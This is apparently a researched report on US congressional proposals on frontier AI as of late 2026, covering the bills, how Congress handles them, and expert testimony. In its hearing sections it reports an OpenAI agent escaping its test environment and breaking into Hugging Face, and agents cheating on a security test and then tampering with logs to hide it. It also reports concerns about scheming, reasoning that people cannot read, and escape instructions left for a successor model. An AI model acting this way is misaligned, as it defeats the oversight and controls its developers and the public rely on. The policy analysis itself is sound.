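# US congressional proposals on transparency, testing and manipulation risks from advanced AI

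## How Congress makes law, and the main AI proposals before it

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have written several bills about the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some would require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. Others would have government testers or licensed private auditors examine the systems, and a few would let a federal official order a system shut down. Separate bills address chatbots that deceive or manipulate their users.

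As of early December 2026, none of the main proposals is law. Republicans control both chambers until January, when Democrats take over after winning the November midterm elections. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), several bills and drafts are circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, but there is no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text.

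### Frontier models, compute, evaluations and preemption

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

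A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters tend to use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Performing that many operations would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each run a quadrillion operations a second. Compute is a convenient legal trigger because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it measures danger only indirectly.

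An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask the model for help with a pathogen, give it a practice network to break into, or watch whether it lies to its operators when a lie would help it finish a task. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) also calls for red teams, which are experts who act as attackers and try to bypass a model's safeguards.

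Testing carries risks of its own. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped its closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including those of the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. Two days later, House members introduced two of the bills described below, and one sponsor, Rep. Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited an escape that week as the sort of incident that should not be kept secret. The incident drew attention to the bills, but work on both had begun before the intrusion was disclosed. The text of one is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, and the other grew out of a June draft.

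The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates AI models. It tests by voluntary agreement and has no power to make a developer hand over a model. Much of the argument over testing is about whether it should remain voluntary.

The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so when Congress legislates on a subject, it can also override state rules on that subject, which is called preemption. California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-safety statutes, and the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets laws of that type, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

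### From a draft to a law

A proposal often starts as a discussion draft, which is bill text that a member publishes for comment before introducing it. A draft has no number and no legal standing. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released his AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). People outside Congress can also draft bills, but only a member can introduce one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has shared its own frontier-safety bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

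When a member introduces a bill, it gets a number beginning with S. in the Senate or H.R. in the House and is referred to one or more committees. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify. The chair also decides whether to schedule a markup, which most bills never get. In a markup, members amend the text and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

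A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control. The House can pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, members can prolong debate, and ending it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without a final vote. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

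This autumn's overhaul of federal permitting rules, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, went through the late stages of Congress in about two months. Senate negotiators published their compromise on 30 September. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to cut off debate and advance the bill, which required 60 votes, and they passed it ten days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) gives the final Senate vote as 63 to 32, but its party breakdown adds up to 62 votes in favour, the figure in HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson had suggested a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but House leaders chose the ordinary one. On 1 December the House passed the Senate's text unchanged by 249 to 176, which is short of two-thirds. The bill then went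 to President Donald Trump, who has said he will sign it.

Two things about that bill matter for AI. First, it reached the House floor without the usual hearings and markups there, as Rep. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, complained in Neenan (2026), *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*. Leaders can therefore bypass committees if they want a bill badly enough. Second, the negotiators put their text into H.R. 2347, a tax bill that the House had already passed. Members regularly add proposals to bills that are further along, and their favorite is the annual defense authorization act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a bipartisan push to attach limits on AI chip exports to this year's version.

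Time is the other constraint, because every bill that has not become law lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor must then reintroduce the bill under a new number and with a new referral, and any committee work starts over. Sens. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI accountability bill in November 2023, during the previous Congress. It lapsed, and the two have spent part of this year revising it with Sen. Ted Cruz.

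The November elections gave Democrats majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats are still four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate debate on their own. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a good number of Republicans would have to join them. Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. A frontier AI law in 2027 would need either his signature or a bipartisan coalition much larger than any that has yet formed around one of these bills.

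### Why the committee matters

Four committees matter most for these proposals: Commerce and Judiciary in the Senate, and Energy and Commerce and Science in the House. Bills are referred by subject matter, so drafting can influence which committee receives them. LegiScan's online record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to House Energy and Commerce, with House Science taking the provisions within its jurisdiction. Its sponsors would have expected roughly this referral, because the bill would create a new office in the Commerce Department and regulate companies in interstate commerce.

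A bill does not always go to the committee its subject suggests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, but the Senate referred it to Commerce, which Cruz chairs. Its sponsors, Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), both sit on Judiciary, which received their bill on companion chatbots, the GUARD Act. They can therefore vote on the GUARD Act in committee, while the progress of the Risk Evaluation Act depends on Cruz, who has his own ideas about AI legislation. When a bill stalls with a committee chair, its sponsors can appeal to congressional leaders. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing those leaders for a vote on one of their AI bills, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

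Committee chairs defend this power. Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work into one place. Cruz replied that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report. Democrats are not united on the issue either. Sen. Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the vote for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has taken no public position on the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel.

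### The main proposals

The table lists the proposals by date. It includes texts that no member has introduced, because some have shaped the debate as much as the numbered bills.

| Proposal | Number | Sponsors | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | S. 2938 | Sens. Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program before they may deploy their most powerful systems |
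| GUARD Act | S. 3062 | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal and others | Introduced 28 October 2025 | Keep companion chatbots away from minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human |
| AI AGENT Act | None (discussion draft) | Sen. Warner (D-VA) | Released 29 June 2026 | Give verified AI agents access to major online platforms and bind them to the user's interests |
| Secure AI Development Act | Senate bill | Sen. Warner | Introduced 21 July 2026 | Require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment |
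| SAFE AI Act | Senate proposal | Sen. Warner | Unveiled July 2026 | Set up federal testing and verification of models and act against AI-generated sexual abuse images |
| FRONTIER Act | H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte (R-CA), Trahan (D-MA) and others | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Require safety plans, incident reports and audits, with emergency powers to restrict a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | H.R. 9917 | Reps. Lieu (D-CA), Moran (R-TX) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Make large AI providers keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let Homeland Security order it |
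| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senate and House bills | Sen. Sanders (I-VT), Rep. Casar (D-TX) | Announced 3 September 2026, introduced later that month | Ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar text | None (not introduced) | Sens. Thune (R-SD), Cruz (R-TX), Klobuchar (D-MN) | Under negotiation, September 2026 | Place a legal duty on developers to prevent severe harm |

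Sen. Mark Warner presented his AI bills as one package, and *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026) covers infrastructure and workers as well as safety. Two of the bills are easy to confuse because they have similar names and both provide for testing. The Secure AI Development Act, which Curi (2026) described in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory. The SAFE AI Act, short for the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act, is largely about sexual images, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. It would stop federal agencies from buying systems able to generate child sexual abuse material and let survivors sue.

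The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar text calls for more caution than the table's other entries because it is known only through press accounts of private talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, who described a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 10 September, Gold (2026) thought senators might introduce the bill within a week, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Thune and Cruz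 are unusually well placed to advance a bill, since Thune is the Senate majority leader and Cruz chairs the committee that would receive it.

Other bills are narrower. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. A bill from Hawley and Sen. Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents.

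### The FRONTIER Act and the June draft

Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Rep. Lori Trahan and four other members as cosponsors. Crowell & Moring's otherwise useful survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), wrongly dates the introduction to June. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a separate discussion draft titled the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, makes clear that the July bill came out of that wider project.

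The two texts differ enough that a summary of one would mislead readers about the other. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has four titles, covering frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It includes sections on AI fraud and free speech, and it would protect whistleblowers. It would also write CAISI into law, with duties that include evaluating American and foreign systems and developing voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act has nine sections and keeps only the core frontier-model provisions. It would give rulemaking and licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and it omits the whistleblower section.

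The July bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, a power that does not appear in the June draft's table of contents. The thresholds for the largest developers changed too. Accounts that mention whistleblower protections or a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers are describing the June draft.

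## What expert witnesses told Congress about advanced AI

Company executives and academics brought many of the ideas in these bills to Congress in 2023, when they described the risks and proposed remedies. Witnesses at a hearing submit written statements and answer questions in public, often under oath. Some of the best-known experts spoke only at closed briefings and forums, which leave much less of a record.

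### May 2023: licenses, or rules for particular uses

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law questioned three witnesses about regulating systems like it. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI methods. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. The two senators, who sponsored the Risk Evaluation Act, have worked together on AI regulation for more than three years.

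Before any of the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal said that companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and that they should be liable for the harm they cause (rush transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

In his spoken statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capability. The corresponding passage of his written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*, reads "licensing or registration requirements". This is looser, because a government can refuse or revoke a license, while registering may involve little more than telling it what you are building. He was firmer when answering questions, proposing a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before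 Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). According to a transcript on Hygonews, he told Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment and that independent experts should audit the results. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and SecurityWeek reported that he wanted the agency to block models that could.

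Marcus also wanted an agency. He proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and monitoring afterward, with the power to recall a product. Much of his concern was about persuasion. He told the senators that AI systems would produce convincing lies on a scale never seen before, and that chatbots would covertly shape people's opinions.

Montgomery disagreed with both men about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to check it for bias, and customers would have a right to know they were dealing with a machine, but nobody would need permission to train a large model. Montgomery also preferred to rely on existing regulators.

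Rules about uses don't cover a general-purpose model until someone applies it, and the model can do damage before then, for example by escaping during a test. Rules about models cover that case, but they depend on a rough proxy for danger, such as training compute, and don't address a small model that a bank uses to deny loans unfairly. Most of the bills on frontier models follow Altman and Marcus in regulating the model or its developer. The bills on chatbots are closer to Montgomery's approach of regulating uses.

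Several senators liked the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters, and said their positions echoed Altman's testimony. Hawley was more skeptical, telling the witnesses that agencies are usually captured by the industries they regulate and asking why Congress shouldn't just let people sue.

### July 2023: biological weapons and loss of control

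The subcommittee turned to more extreme risks on 25 July 2023. It heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei testified that the models of the day could supply some of the hard-to-find steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and that models might be able to supply all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to require safety tests before release, some of them run by outside testers and government national security experts. He also asked for funding for the government's standards institute to improve the tests, and for better security for chips and models.

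Bengio asked for licensing, independent audits and liability rules. He also proposed a network of secure laboratories, under international oversight, to work on defenses against AI systems that had escaped human control. Russell preferred a short list of prohibitions. He proposed that operators would have to shut off any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and that developers would have to recall systems that broke other rules, such as a ban on helping terrorists build weapons. Three years later, OpenAI's agents did break into other companies' computers. This December, AP quoted Russell comparing AI companies' pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette".

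The July witnesses agreed with one another more than the May witnesses had, but they relied on different safeguards. Amodei's plan works only if the tests find the danger, so he wanted to fund better ones. Russell's prohibitions apply to a system's behavior, even behavior no tester anticipated, but the system may already have caused harm by the time an operator shuts it off.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

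On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law. It was a short statement of principles without a bill number, and it left most details to later drafting.

The main proposal was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. Companies would have to register with this body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators included to reduce the risk of regulatory capture that Hawley had raised in May.

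The other four parts covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and consumers and children. Victims could sue AI companies, and the companies could not invoke Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The government would use export controls to keep advanced chips and models from adversaries. Developers would disclose information about their models' training data and limits, and the public would have a database of adverse incidents. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer human review. None of the five parts dealt with whistleblowers.

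The subcommittee discussed the plan on 12 September with Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith welcomed the plan and supported licenses for advanced models in high-risk uses. He asked for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, so that people could slow or stop it. Dally thought fears of an uncontrollable general intelligence belonged to science fiction. He argued that no single country or company could hold back AI development, because models are easy to move and people can build them anywhere.

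Hartzog argued that the usual remedies, including transparency, bias reduction and ethics codes, were half measures. A company can disclose how its product exploits people and continue to exploit them. He wanted bans on some designs and uses, and a duty of loyalty that would stop companies from using AI against the interests of the people who trust it. This directly challenged bills that rely mainly on disclosure. Sen. Warner's draft AI AGENT Act has a similar idea, binding agents to the user's interests, though there is no evidence that Warner got it from Hartzog.

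### The closed forums of 2023

The day after that hearing, Sen. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". At these private meetings, senators listened to invited guests, who at the first forum included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The forums ran until December and covered subjects from jobs and elections to what the organizers called doomsday scenarios. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap based on the forums, in which they recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and development. They also asked committees to consider when the government should require a model to be evaluated before release, but did not propose a statute.

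Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had objected to the format before the forums began. Hickok had testified to the House Oversight Committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), they argue that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check the executives' claims. They think the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills in that Congress. Schumer attributed the failure to Republicans walking away from the negotiations.

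The complaint about the record is fair, although Schumer's office posted many participants' written statements, and the guests included union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics as well as executives. The claim about the bills is harder to accept, because Blumenthal and Hawley held open hearings in the same months, with full transcripts and considerable press coverage, and their framework didn't become law either. Some senators also think the effort achieved too little. Sen. Hickenlooper told WFTV that Congress had not made enough progress since the 2023 meetings, and that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything".

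### Former employees testify in 2024

On 17 September 2024, the Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at or overseen leading AI companies. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board, William Saunders had been a researcher there, Margaret Mitchell had led an AI ethics team at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around its access controls and steal its most advanced models. He wanted a safe way for employees to report such concerns to the government and independent testing of companies' claims. Toner asked for disclosure requirements, research on measuring AI capabilities, an industry of outside auditors and clearer liability. She also wanted stronger whistleblower protection, because existing laws mostly protect employees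 who report illegal conduct, and many dangerous practices in AI development are legal.

Mitchell emphasized documentation and careful testing for foreseeable uses. She was lead author on the 2019 paper that introduced model cards, public documents that describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Harris focused on incentives. He had concluded from his time at Meta that voluntary self-regulation does not work.

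The witnesses focused on different risks. Toner and Saunders took seriously the companies' aim of building AI as capable as people, and Saunders thought it could happen in as little as three years. Mitchell and Harris spent more time on harms that were already visible, such as bias and deception. The witnesses' requests still overlapped, because better information from inside the companies would help with either kind of harm.

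### Altman's change of position

The White House and the Senate majority had changed hands by the next major hearing, "Winning the AI Race", which the Senate Commerce Committee held on 8 May 2025 with Cruz as chairman. All four witnesses came from industry. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) lists them as Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. They mostly asked for more electricity, faster permits, a skilled workforce and export rules that would let American companies sell abroad.

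Altman told the committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the country's lead. He still supported some regulation, but wanted a single light-touch federal approach. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, in which he proposed licensing companies and requiring models to pass tests before deployment. Licensing a company differs from approving each model, but a test that can stop a release is a form of approval.

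Altman continued to support testing but dropped his proposal that the government have the power to refuse a release. In June 2026 he urged Congress to fund testing at the Commerce Department and to reject a requirement for approval before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). On 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how far superintelligent AI should be allowed to outstrip humans. The Business Times' article on the essay, *‘Beyond our control’*, doesn't specify who would set the limits, so it isn't clear whether Altman has returned to supporting licensing.

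Amodei's position has changed less. In his essay that day, he asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt a model too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed barring developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. In 2023 he had asked for tests before release. His newer proposals also cover how companies use models internally.

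In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark told the House select committee on China that the government should test powerful models for national security risks. Parents of children harmed by chatbots testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that September. In December, two House Homeland Security subcommittees questioned Logan Graham, who ran Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, after the company disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign.

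### Questions and closed meetings after the July 2026 incident

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led to private meetings before public testimony. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman and Nvidia's Huang were due to meet Sen. Warner within about a week. In August, House Democrats called for AI executives to testify under oath, but they were in the minority and needed Speaker Johnson to make it happen. They also sent OpenAI 23 written questions, including one on whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). On 14 September, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Johnson preferred a meeting with top executives, according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided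 US Congress struggles to act* (The Straits Times).

Sen. Bernie Sanders organized the best-known of the closed sessions, held at the Capitol on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named three expected guests: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Sanders's letter to colleagues cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had publicly accused the leading companies of not taking the danger seriously.

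There is no transcript or sworn testimony because this was a briefing, not a hearing, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). The public knows only what participants told reporters. Asked how long Congress had to put safeguards in place, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI, a process he expected to get out of control unless people slowed it down, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

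Sanders had invited both parties, but Kennedy was the only Republican who came. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report that draws on NBC News, reports that he said afterward that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would deserve serious attention. He didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

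Witnesses testified publicly about the incident on 30 September 2026, before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Their written statements are in the official record, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026). Altman did not testify. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

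Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said his organization had investigated AI agents that found ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that he asked the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He warned that people cannot closely supervise agents that do so much work so quickly, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

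Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where some models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. He asked Congress to require evaluations while a model is being developed and used internally. These would catch problems that arise too early for a pre-release test, such as when OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation. The Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, requires developers to comply by the time they deploy a model.

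Hobbhahn also wanted developers to preserve their models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering, because investigators can read it for signs of deception. This reasoning may already be getting harder to read. When Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He was referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning, when researchers studied it last year, was not entirely in English or fully understandable. Training other models to translate such reasoning seemed to him a "very brittle solution".

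Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a future in which companies let AI systems manage the development of their successors with little human supervision. Hobbhahn thought the leading companies could build fully automated AI researchers within two years.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, focused on what happens after an accident. He testified that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law already give victims some ways to sue, but that hacking statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to provide when an AI agent acted without instructions. He wanted Congress to consider making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were careful, when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

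Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos was more concerned with potential victims. He said AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks on industrial systems and lets less skilled people carry them out. In one case, an AI system directed an attacker toward the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette asked for updated laws on sharing threat information and a clear federal contact for operators under attack. His proposals would help even if AI developers, the focus of most of the debate, changed nothing.

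The senators were divided, mainly over China. Joni Ernst of Iowa argued that China would not pause if the US did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that worry. Gallego doubted that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan.

### How far the testimony shaped the bills

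Sponsors of the main proposals rarely credit a witness, and the bills rarely repeat a witness's distinctive wording. These would be the clearest evidence that a witness shaped a bill. Most of the remaining evidence is that a witness asked for something and a similar provision appeared later.

Expert testimony most plausibly influenced the proposal for licensing. Blumenthal did not include licensing in his opening proposals in May 2023, but Altman asked for it that day and Bengio asked for it in July. Blumenthal and Hawley heard both witnesses, and in September they made licensing the first item in their framework, despite Hawley's earlier doubts about agencies. Still, Graham was already working with Sen. Elizabeth Warren on a separate plan to license large technology platforms, so the idea did not depend on any one witness.

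Licenses for developers then largely disappeared from the proposals with the broadest support. The FRONTIER Act would license the private bodies that audit developers, but not the developers. The Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing before deployment, is closer to the framework. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* mentions the framework as the senators' earlier work, but neither senator credited a witness in his statement at the launch.

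The timing suggests that witnesses did not simply persuade Congress to support outside testing. Blumenthal had called for mandatory tests and independent access before the first witness took the oath, though later witnesses may have strengthened his case and supplied detail. Proposals for testing have since spread well beyond the Judiciary subcommittee. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks included a power for the commerce secretary to send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and Klobuchar has said she wants developers to work with government experts on testing. Neither detail points to a particular hearing.

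The FRONTIER Act's wording on incident reporting most closely matches that of a state law, California's frontier AI statute of September 2025. Both use the terms "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer", and both define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. California's legislators had drawn on a report by academics whom the governor had asked for advice, so experts do seem to have shaped the federal text, but indirectly, through the state law. Painter testified two months after the bill was introduced. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan has since been reworking it to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Both changes fit what witnesses said in September, but company leaders and outside groups were asking for similar things.

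Sen. Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its restrictive employment agreements in August 2024, a month before Saunders and Toner asked Congress for whistleblower protection. He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but his earlier letter suggests that their testimony wasn't what first drew him to the issue. Obernolte co-sponsored the House version of the bill, which may explain why his June 2026 draft included a section protecting whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act omitted that section, for reasons his co-sponsorship doesn't explain.

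In two recent cases, senators announced their plans before the expert spoke. Hawley announced his plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design the day before Ohm testified, and that standard is easier on companies than the strict liability Ohm recommended. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced their superintelligence ban on 3 September, nearly two weeks before Hinton's briefing, and unveiled it a week after the briefing (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Both senators probably chose witnesses who could help build support for plans they already had. This is a normal use of a hearing, and it's one reason why similarity between testimony and a bill is weak evidence that the testimony shaped the bill.

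### Were the companies writing their own rules?

The suspicion that AI companies were shaping the law to suit themselves came up at the first hearing. Marcus warned that Congress might produce something that looked like regulation but changed little, while burdening small companies so heavily that only the big ones could comply. A license requirement could have this effect, since OpenAI could afford the lawyers and testing but a startup might not. Altman replied that the requirements should fall on the most capable models, including his own company's, and leave smaller firms and open-source projects alone. The bills partly follow this approach by setting thresholds for compute and revenue.

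People with no AI company to protect also made the 2023 proposals, which is a better defense of them. Bengio and Russell wanted tougher rules than Altman did. The industry itself was divided over licensing, which IBM opposed.

The critics have a stronger case on companies' access to lawmakers. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the private Senate Commerce talks. OpenAI held dozens of meetings with lawmakers in the same weeks that its chief executive declined to answer questions in public. Lawmakers need to talk to developers, who know things about their models that nobody else does, but Marcus and Bengio can't easily dispute claims made in private meetings.

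Independent experts also depend on the companies to some extent. METR works with AI developers to study their models, and evaluators like it need access that a developer can refuse. Congressional committees can get around this by subpoenaing documents and witnesses. Democrats will control that power in both chambers from January, and Sen. Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas they will issue.

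## Which models and companies the bills would cover

Altman told senators in 2023 that regulation should fall on the most capable models and spare small firms. The bills set the cutoff by training compute, company finances, the cost of training or a model's abilities. These cutoffs differ so much that one bill would order a lab to stop work while several others would not regulate it.

### Compute and company size

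Only foundation models can count as frontier models under the FRONTIER Act. These are models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a system built only to forecast the weather would not qualify, however large it was. In the House text, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size.

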